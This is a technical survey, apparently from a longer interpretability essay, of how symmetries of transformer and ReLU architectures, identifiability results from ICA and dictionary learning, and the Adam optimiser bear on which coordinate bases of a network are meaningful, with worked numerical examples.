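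Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that standard attention has no other symmetries, under technical conditions such as full-rank matrices, so no symmetry mixes one head with another. This makes heads better candidates for counting than the coordinates inside them, though it doesn't show that each head does one job. Wang and Wang find more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. This fits the usual design of that size, which has 12 layers of 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, since $12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$. In GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the permitted changes preserved the output to machine precision, and others caused large errors.

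Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the map $g$ between queries and keys. To represent word order, it groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs turn at different speeds. For every position, $g$ must now give the same result whether it is applied before or after this turning. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations that qualify turn each pair separately. More generally, according to Wang and Wang, $g$ can multiply each pair by a complex number, which turns and rescales it. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free choices falls from $64^2 = 4{,}096$ to 64. Rotary encoding doesn't act on the values, so it doesn't restrict them.

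Rotary encoding therefore singles out planes but no particular axes within them. Rotating the pair (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), so the number of active coordinates rises from one to two while the number of active pairs stays at one.

Researchers can also look for measures that no symmetry changes. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives one such measure, of how strongly a head can respond to rotary encoding. Calculating it doesn't require running the model on any text. The paper compares this measure with whether heads are induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. A count of active coordinates in a query could not support such a finding, because two copies of the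 same model in different coordinates could have different counts.

### The neurons

The absolute-value network shows why a general rotation does not pass through ReLU. When $x = 3$, its two neurons receive 3 and −3. Rotating by 45 degrees after the ReLU gives the values $(u, v)$ from the rotation analyst's account, but rotating before it gives nothing:

$$(3,-3)\xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }(3,0)\xrightarrow{\ \text{rotate}\ }(2.12,-2.12)$$

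$$(3,-3)\xrightarrow{\ \text{rotate}\ }(0,-4.24)\xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }(0,0)$$

If the rotation comes first, every positive input ends up at (0, 0), so no later matrix can recover the answer. But changing the neuron's output weight can undo a rescaling by a positive number.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives a short proof that if an invertible linear map $A$ satisfies $\text{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for some matrix $B$ and every $x$, then $A$ only reorders coordinates and rescales them by positive factors. Let $e_k$ be the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

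1. Putting $x = -e_k$ makes the right side zero, so column $k$ of $A$ has no negative entries.
2. Putting $x = e_k$ then shows that $A$ and $B$ have the same columns, so $B = A$.
3. Suppose some row of $A$ had two positive entries, $a$ in column $k$ and $b$ in column $l$. For $x = a\,e_l - b\,e_k$, that row gives $ab - ba = 0$ on the left side but $ab > 0$ on the right, which is a contradiction.

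Each row therefore has a single positive entry, and $A$ only reorders and rescales.

Reordering the neurons of a ReLU layer, or rescaling them by positive numbers, leaves every active count unchanged. The only other changes that do so involve rescaling by a negative number, which isn't a symmetry of ReLU. An engineer who stays within the symmetries therefore can't change the active count of a ReLU layer, but can give a query vector almost any active count.

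*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out the corresponding maps for other nonlinearities. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, permits only reordering. If there is no nonlinearity, every invertible map works. The paper also proves that any finite set of directions that ReLU's symmetries map onto itself must lie along the neurons' axes, so one can recover those axes from the symmetries alone. This supports the neuron analyst's appeal to the ReLU.

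In one experiment, researchers trained a small image classifier, transformed the values entering a ReLU layer, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings and rescalings did.

Many current language models use gated neurons, whose value is the product of two numbers, only one of which goes through a nonlinearity. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying the other number by a constant and dividing the neuron's output weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. The constant can be negative, so the sign of such a neuron's activation is a matter of convention.

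This matters for active counts because analysts have to set a threshold for such neurons, and rescaling can move a neuron across it. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 could change it from "inactive" to "active" without changing what the model does. Analysts can avoid this by applying the threshold to the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream, which is the size of its activation times the length of its output weight vector.

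Some ReLU networks have further symmetries. Zhao and colleagues describe a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(ax + b)$. It outputs zero for every input both when $a = b = 0$ and when $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, and no rescaling turns one setting into the other. They cite a proof that ReLU networks with a single hidden layer have no further symmetries unless two neurons switch on at the same boundary.

Even a count that no symmetry changes can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, an engineer can widen a layer by replacing a neuron with two copies and halving each copy's output weights. The function stays the same, but the number of active neurons rises by one on every input that activates the original neuron.

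| Place in the transformer | Changes that preserve the output | A quantity that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with RMSNorm and its scales absorbed | one rotation of the whole stream | lengths and angles |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | any invertible map in each head | rank of $W_QW_K^\top$ |
| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | turning and rescaling each pair | number of active pairs |
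| Values | any invertible map in each head | rank of the value–output product |
| ReLU neurons | reordering, positive rescaling | active count |
| Gated neurons | reordering, rescaling the number that skips the nonlinearity | size of each neuron's contribution to the stream |

### If any coordinates are allowed

So far every change of coordinates has been linear. Without that restriction, an analyst can reduce any network to a single component. Suppose a network's output depends on three activations through

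$$y = h_1 + h_2h_3.$$

The analyst defines new coordinates $c_1 = h_1 + h_2h_3$, $c_2 = h_2$ and $c_3 = h_3$. These lose no information, since $h_1 = c_1 - c_2c_3$. The output is now $c_1$, so only one component matters. The same method works for any network with one output. The analyst makes the output a coordinate and keeps enough of the old coordinates to recover the rest. If a network has many outputs, the analyst can interleave their digits to form a single number.

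The third analyst of the absolute-value network did this by naming the whole network "abs". A rotation would have been enough there, because the output is a linear function of the two neurons' values. For the same reason, an analyst who looks only at the last layer of a larger network never needs more components than the network has outputs.

The count collapses because it ignores the length of the definitions. Program length would include them, since a program that prints $c_1$ would have to contain the whole calculation that the analyst was supposed to explain. To keep counting components, an analyst needs either some other restriction on coordinates, such as permitting only the symmetries of the architecture, or an assumption about the data, such as that each input involves only a few components.

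### An earlier case: flat and sharp minima

Researchers who study generalisation, a network's performance on new data, had a similar problem. Training searches for weights that make the loss as small as possible. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. According to a long-standing hypothesis, flat minima generalise better. One argument for it is that the weights at a flat minimum have a shorter description length, because we can state them less precisely and so use fewer bits.

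Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that several standard measures of flatness depend on how the network is parameterized. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged.

A network with one neuron, $y = w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$, is enough to see the effect. Suppose the only training example is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. For positive $w_1$, the squared error is $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, which is zero whenever $w_1w_2 = 1$. At such a point, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

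$$\begin{pmatrix}2w_2^2 & 2\\ 2 & 2w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the curvature in the steepest direction is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. With both weights equal to 1, the curvature is 4. With $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$, it is 200.02, although the network computes the same function and must generalise equally well.

Dinh and colleagues prove that one can make the curvature of any minimum arbitrarily large in this way, unless the curvature is zero in every direction. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. In such a network, this region has infinite volume for every minimum where no layer's weights are all zero, so those minima are all equally flat. If one allows any change of variables, not just rescaling, one can make chosen minima flatter or sharper than others, much as free choice of coordinates reduces every network to one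 component. They conclude that flatness "can not be divorced from the particular parametrization". They do not dispute that the flatter minima found by ordinary training often generalise better.

Later researchers looked for measures that rescaling does not change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the one-neuron network, the curvature along $w_1$ is $2w_2^2$, and multiplying it by $w_1^2$ gives 2 at every minimum. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size.

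The symmetry leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged, but adaptive sharpness did not predict generalisation well when Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested it on modern image and language models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Among 56 image transformers trained from scratch, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. It tended to correlate more strongly with training settings, such as the learning rate, than with generalisation.

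Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that such measures fail on transformers because they ignore the larger symmetries inside attention. A measure that is unchanged by rescaling can still change under the other invertible maps that an attention head permits. They propose treating all the weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and measuring sharpness in the resulting quotient space.

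In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) proves that flatness in a space with the symmetries removed limits the error on new data, under assumptions about how well the training examples cover the possible inputs. But measuring curvature in that space requires a notion of distance between points, which the theory takes as given, so the analyst still has to choose one.

Rankings of components can also depend on the choice of coordinates. One way to rank attention heads is by gradient size, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a head's weights. If a head's query weights are multiplied by 10 and its key weights are divided by 10, the model's output stays the same, but the gradient for the query weights shrinks tenfold and the gradient for the key weights grows tenfold. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that this can change the ranking.

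## When the sparsest description is unique

An analyst restricted to the symmetries of the architecture can still rotate the residual stream. Assumptions about the data can narrow the choice further, and under some of them only one set of axes fits, apart from their order and scale. Reordering and rescaling the axes don't change how many are active, so such a result would also settle the active count.

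### Two voices and two microphones

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, so

$$x = As,$$

where $s$ holds the two voices, $x$ holds the two recordings and $A$ holds the four weights, which nobody knows. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. It assumes that they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other. Comon (1994), in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?*, describes it as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components depend on one another as little as possible.

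Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate the idea with two sources that are each equally likely to take any value between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. A plot of one against the other fills a square. Mixing them with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along the columns of $A$, which are (2, 2) and (3, 1). Anyone who can see the parallelogram can read off the columns, up to order and length.

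Sources that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, form a round cloud instead of a square. Mixing stretches the cloud into an ellipse, whose shape depends only on the covariance matrix $AA^\top$. Rotating the sources before mixing them replaces $A$ with $AQ$, which has the same covariance matrix because $QQ^\top$ is the identity. For a rotation of 45 degrees,

$$AQ = \begin{pmatrix}3.54&0.71\\2.12&-0.71\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (AQ)(AQ)^\top = AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix}13&7\\7&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

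If the sources are Gaussian, the two mixing matrices produce exactly the same distribution of recordings, so we can't distinguish them with any amount of data. If the sources are uniform, the second matrix produces a parallelogram with edges along (5, 3) and (1, −1), which looks very different from the parallelogram the first matrix produces.

To find the right rotation, ICA algorithms rely on the tendency of a sum of independent variables to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. One way to measure this is kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. If two independent sources have variance 1 and the same kurtosis $\kappa$, the kurtosis of $y = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta$ satisfies

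$$\kappa_y - 3 = (\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)(\kappa - 3).$$

The first bracket is 1 when $y$ is one of the sources and falls to ½ at 45 degrees. The uniform sources have a kurtosis of 1.8, and an equal mixture of them has a kurtosis of 2.4. An algorithm can therefore find the sources by rotating the axes until the kurtosis is as far from 3 as possible. Researchers have used the same statistic to look for privileged directions in transformers.

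Comon proved that if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the recordings determine $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, the proof uses the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem. This theorem implies that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

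ICA relies on the sources being independent and doesn't assume sparsity, so it can identify the components even when the number of active components doesn't distinguish one basis from another. The uniform sources are almost never exactly zero, so two components are active in practically every basis, yet the data still single out one basis.

### More directions than dimensions

Standard ICA assumes no more sources than recordings, which rules out superposition. Sparsity can identify more directions than there are dimensions. If a plane contains three feature directions, no two parallel, and each input activates exactly one feature, the data lie on three lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of three directions that describes every input with one active component must have one direction along each line, so it differs from the original only in order and scale.

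*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a general version. Each data point is $y = Aa$, where the $m$ columns of $A$ are the dictionary and at most $k$ entries of $a$ are non-zero. The theorem has two main conditions.

- **The dictionary.** Two different lists of at most $k$ active components must never produce the same data point. This "spark condition" requires any $2k$ columns to be linearly independent, so the space needs at least $2k$ dimensions.
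- **The sample.** The data must cover the possible combinations of components. It is enough to have $k+1$ random examples of every possible set of $k$ components.

Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with at most $k$ active components is the original, up to order and scale.

The second condition is hard to meet. With 10 components, two active at a time, there are 45 possible pairs, so 135 examples are enough. With 4,096 components, the size of the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues mostly analysed, and 10 active at a time, the formula gives about $4 \times 10^{30}$ examples.

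Far fewer examples are enough under stronger assumptions. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that, with high probability, the number needed for a dictionary of $n$ directions in $n$ dimensions is at most proportional to $n \log n$. But it assumes that each component switches on at random, independently of the others, whereas in real text a mention of tax law makes a mention of money more likely.

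*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that a little noise changes the recovered dictionary only slightly. It extends this guarantee to the dictionary that minimises the total number of non-zero entries, so under some conditions "fewest active components" has essentially one answer.

Hillar and Sommer also describe a demonstration in which researchers used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs into half as many numbers, then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed data. The dictionary looked like noise, but by correlating its activations with the original patches, they recovered the small striped patterns that sparse coding normally finds in uncompressed photographs.

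The theorem supports the neuron analyst's description of the absolute-value network. All of that network's activations, such as (3, 0) and (0, 2), lie along the two neurons' axes, so the neurons are the only pair of directions that never needs more than one active component. The third analyst's single component, "abs", is not an alternative here, because no single direction can reconstruct both (3, 0) and (0, 2). We can make this argument for the neurons without mentioning the ReLU, but it concerns only how to describe the activations, and the output still depends on $u$ alone.

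### When the mixing is not linear

Factors such as lighting, position and shape combine nonlinearly in a photograph, and machine learning researchers have tried to recover them from such mixtures. They call a representation disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the models and the data.

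The proof starts with any set of independent factors that has a probability density and constructs a second set in four steps. The new factors are also independent and have the same distribution, but they mix all the original factors.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each uniform value into a Gaussian one.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values, which leaves them Gaussian and independent.
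4. Reverse the first two steps.

Suppose lighting and position are already uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees:

| Lighting, position | As Gaussian values | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | −0.91, 0.91 | 0.18, 0.82 |

Changing only the lighting changes both new factors. An image generator that takes the new factors, converts them back and then draws the picture produces the same images as the original generator, with the same probabilities. A method given only the images therefore can't determine which pair of factors is the original, much as observations before $t$ can't distinguish green from grue. Rotations were a problem only for Gaussian sources in linear ICA, but a nonlinear map can make any source Gaussian, so here they are a problem for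 all sources.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with known true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the choice of training objective explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. A model with poor settings and a lucky random start could easily beat one with the best settings and an unlucky start. Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise the good runs without labels. Settings that had worked on another data set beat randomly chosen settings only 59.3 percent of the time.

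Disentanglement may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, since real images may have structure that rules out the alternatives. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) reviews three kinds of structure that can make the factors identifiable: dependence between successive time points, distributions that change over time, and an additional observed variable that influences the factors.

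Changing distributions help because the components must then be independent in every period. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first period, and the first source's variance rises to 4 in the second. A 45-degree rotation goes unnoticed in the first period, but in the second it gives the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The non-zero off-diagonal entries show that the rotated components are correlated, so they can't be the sources. Time-contrastive learning applies the idea to nonlinear mixtures. It divides a recording into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each data point came from. To do this well, the network must learn how the sources' distributions change between segments. Under the method's assumptions, this recovers each source up to a transformation of that source alone.

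### Looking for sparse interactions

For a neural network, an analyst can also use how one layer affects the next. One idea is to rotate each layer's activations so that every direction influences only a few directions in the next layer. The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, measures this influence.

On a single input, the search always succeeds. For example, turning both the input and output axes by 45 degrees gives

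$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular value decomposition provides a pair of rotations that makes any square matrix diagonal, so finding rotations that make the Jacobian sparse on one input is no evidence of structure. It would be more informative if the same rotations made the Jacobian sparse on many inputs, because the nonlinearities change the Jacobian from one input to the next.

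Another test is to choose a middle layer's axes twice, once to simplify its connections with the layer before it and once to simplify its connections with the layer after it. These two sets of axes generally differ, so finding the same axes both times would suggest that they reflect the structure of the network's computation. Under superposition, though, a layer has more features than axes, so the search could fail even if the features interact sparsely.

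### Thousands of circuits in a tiny network

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards pick out a single way of doing so. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

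They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly with the rest deleted, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

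As Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

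Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different parts of a network, but both are true if the network contains two working copies of the mechanism. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of noise in the experiment, so it constrains explanations little. When a network had to compute up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell. This suggests that richer tasks would reduce the number of explanations, though not necessarily to one.

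Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser circuits did not single out one explanation, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one. Dictionary theorems don't apply here because they compare descriptions that all reconstruct the same activations as sparse sums, whereas circuits can leave out different neurons and still produce the same output.

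They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to show that the parts it omits have no effect. But they also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

In the XOR experiment, each step of an algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. Many researchers allow a step to correspond to a direction instead. They apply an invertible map to a layer's activations, replace some of the new coordinates with their values from another input, map the result back and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is how often the resulting output matches the algorithm's prediction. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations, but the underlying theory of causal abstraction doesn't require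 this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
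- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are plausible for language models, at least approximately. Roughly, the theorem holds because a layer's activations then identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would have computed and store the result in a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network give the required answer. The same trick turned $h_1 + h_2h_3$ into a single coordinate.

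Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduced two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ended with Kristi giving something to someone, so the right continuation was "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate step, which determined the order of the names. When the maps were small neural networks, the accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task, and it suggests that the map was doing the computation attributed to the model.

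Rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only after full training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's, so even a rotation may contribute part of the solution.

The restriction also affects which layers researchers find a step in. In another experiment, a small network received four items and had to determine whether the first two and the last two were both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. Using rotations, Sutter and colleagues found the intermediate comparisons in early layers but much less well in the third. Using nonlinear maps, they found these comparisons almost perfectly in every layer.

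### Which assumptions can be tested

The results that give a unique description all add an assumption about the sources, the permitted maps or the interventions whose effects an explanation must predict. Some of these assumptions are easier to test than others.

Researchers can partly test assumptions about the sources after finding a candidate description. If a linear transformation gives independent components, at most one of them Gaussian, Comon's theorem implies that the transformation is unique up to reordering and rescaling the components. Most data have no such transformation, so this test can fail. A dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly from a few components shows that a sparse description exists. Whether that description is unique depends on the spark condition, but checking every set of $2k$ columns is impractical for a large dictionary. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct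 activations only approximately, and different random starts often give partly different dictionaries, so the theorems don't guarantee that the autoencoders' features are the right ones.

None of this rules out nonlinear alternatives, since Locatello and colleagues' construction works on any independent components. Changes in the sources over time could exclude many of these alternatives, but only if the sources change in the way the method assumes.

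The assumption that a network represents variables linearly is harder to test. A better fit from nonlinear maps is no evidence against it, because nonlinear maps include rotations as a special case and will fit at least as well on the training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers have found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks. The architecture gives some reason to expect linearity, because each layer reads the residual stream through a matrix and can pick out a linearly represented variable in one step. This makes linear representations easy to use but doesn't show that the network uses no others.

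Accuracy on new data is a better test of a map than its fit to the training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that had captured how the model keeps track of names should have worked on both sets. Applying the same method to an untrained network is another useful check.

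Because researchers control the network, they can easily require an explanation to predict the effects of more interventions. This can eliminate some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. But copying activations from more inputs won't help if the map is unrestricted, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem already covers every intervention of that kind.

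## Why trained networks favour some coordinates

The theorems about unique descriptions depend on assumptions that researchers can't fully check in a language model. Another way to choose axes is to check whether a trained network's activations already line up with some of them. Researchers call such a basis privileged, but they use the word in three senses. It can mean that the architecture contains an operation, such as ReLU on neurons, that would give different results along other axes. It can mean that the activations line up with the axes statistically, for example because a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Or it can mean that people find the axes meaningful, which is a separate question.

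A basis can be privileged in one of these senses but not in another. The best-known example is the residual stream, whose axes are special in trained models even though the architecture does not distinguish them from other directions.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This puzzled Elhage and colleagues, who expected a large feature to point in an arbitrary direction and so be spread thinly over all the coordinates. They looked for the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran 131,072 tokens through it and called a coordinate an outlier if its value went above 6 or below −6 on any token. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers.

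The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis. For a single token, the kurtosis of the activation vector's $d$ coordinates is

$$\frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is their average. They argue that this should be about 3 if no basis is privileged:

1. Without a privileged basis, each feature has a random direction.
2. One can generate a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescaling the whole vector.
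3. The activation vector is a sum of such directions, and a sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian.
4. The coordinates of the activation vector should therefore look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3.

One large coordinate is enough to raise the kurtosis sharply. If 1,279 coordinates follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. In the real model, the kurtosis averaged over many tokens was far above 3 in the standard coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

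A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features could have Gaussian activations.

### Looking for the cause

LayerNorm, the obvious candidate, does not seem to be why trained networks favour some coordinates. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that subtracts nothing and has a single scale for the whole vector, so it works the same way in any rotated basis. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

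Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the residual stream of the trained model and adjusted its matrices to match. On average this made the loss slightly worse, but by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts.

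Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two new models with rotations built in. The first applied the same fixed random rotation to the activations whenever a layer read from the stream, and the inverse rotation whenever a layer wrote to it. The second used a separate random rotation for every read and every write. Both models performed essentially as well as the original.

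| Model | Coordinates of the residual stream | Coordinates in which the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | heavy tails | the same coordinates |
| One shared rotation | kurtosis almost exactly 3 | heavy tails, much like the original |
| Independent rotations | kurtosis almost exactly 3 | slight tails, mainly in early layers |

In the model with the shared rotation, the large values follow the coordinates in which the layers compute, not the stream's own axes. The model with independent rotations shows that one layer alone produces only a small effect. The large outliers appear when all the layers use the same coordinates and reinforce one another.

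The model with the shared rotation also shows how the kurtosis test can miss a privileged basis. Measuring only its residual stream gives a kurtosis of 3 and no sign of special axes, but undoing the rotation reveals them.

Elhage and colleagues ruled out the other candidates and suspected the optimiser, Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. They called this conclusion provisional because they hadn't trained a model with a different optimiser and because some mechanism nobody had thought of might also be at work.

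### How Adam singles out axes

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and uses them to give each weight its own step size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the overall step size, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting its averages at zero, $m_i$ is the gradient and $v_i$ is its square. Every weight therefore moves by about $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient.

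Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient is (3, 1). SGD moves the weights in the direction (−3, −1), but Adam moves them in the direction (−1, −1), which is 27 degrees away. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), and both optimisers move directly against it. The loss is the same in both descriptions, but Adam takes a different path in each.

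Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that the squaring is the cause. Squaring each coordinate and then rotating doesn't give the same result as rotating and then squaring. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem, so Adam's path stays the same under those changes. These are also the only rotations and reflections that leave every count of active components unchanged, so Adam and such counts depend on the choice of axes in much the same way.

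Singh tested the effect inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the output unchanged. Each test trained a pair of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks computed exactly the same function at the start, but one had rotated query and key weights, and both received the same data in the same order. With SGD, they continued to compute the same function, apart from rounding errors. With Adam, they differed after one step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that differed only by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the products $W_QW_K^\top$ in the two networks differed by 56 percent. A modified Adam that uses one shared step size for all weights kept the pairs matched, as SGD did.

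The optimiser also affected a quantity that doesn't depend on the analyst's coordinates. For each head, Singh measured how training changed the query–key product and calculated that change's effective rank, which is roughly the number of singular values that matter. The effective rank averaged 12.3 with SGD, 14.2 with the shared step size and 17.1 with Adam.

Not every difference between Adam and SGD comes from the broken symmetry. In another of Singh's experiments, the optimisers had to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. Adam's relative error was 0.57, and it fell to 0.20 with a shared step size. A version that restored the rotation symmetry but let step sizes differ between rows had an error of 0.46. The broken symmetry therefore accounted for about 30 percent of the gap, and unequal step sizes for the rest.

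Training the same language model with and without Adam tests whether the optimiser causes the outliers in the residual stream. In a small model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbs above 100 with Adam. It stays at about 0 with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them separately for each parameter. SGD takes about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Replacing Adam is therefore enough to remove the outliers in this model. SGD may still produce special directions, but nothing in SGD should make them line up with the axes.

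### Normalisation makes the outliers larger

The rotation argument explains how Adam can favour the standard axes, but not why a few coordinates become so large. He, Noci and colleagues varied both the optimiser and the architecture in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024). They used a different kurtosis, which compares the coordinates' typical sizes over many tokens. It equals 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size and $d$ when a single one dominates.

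Lower learning rates reduced the outliers, and so did a larger $\varepsilon$, which makes Adam's step sizes more equal. Replacing Adam with SOAP had a larger effect. SOAP rotates the weights into a basis that it computes from the gradients, applies Adam there and rotates back. In a 125-million-parameter language model, the switch to SOAP reduced the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved the model's predictions.

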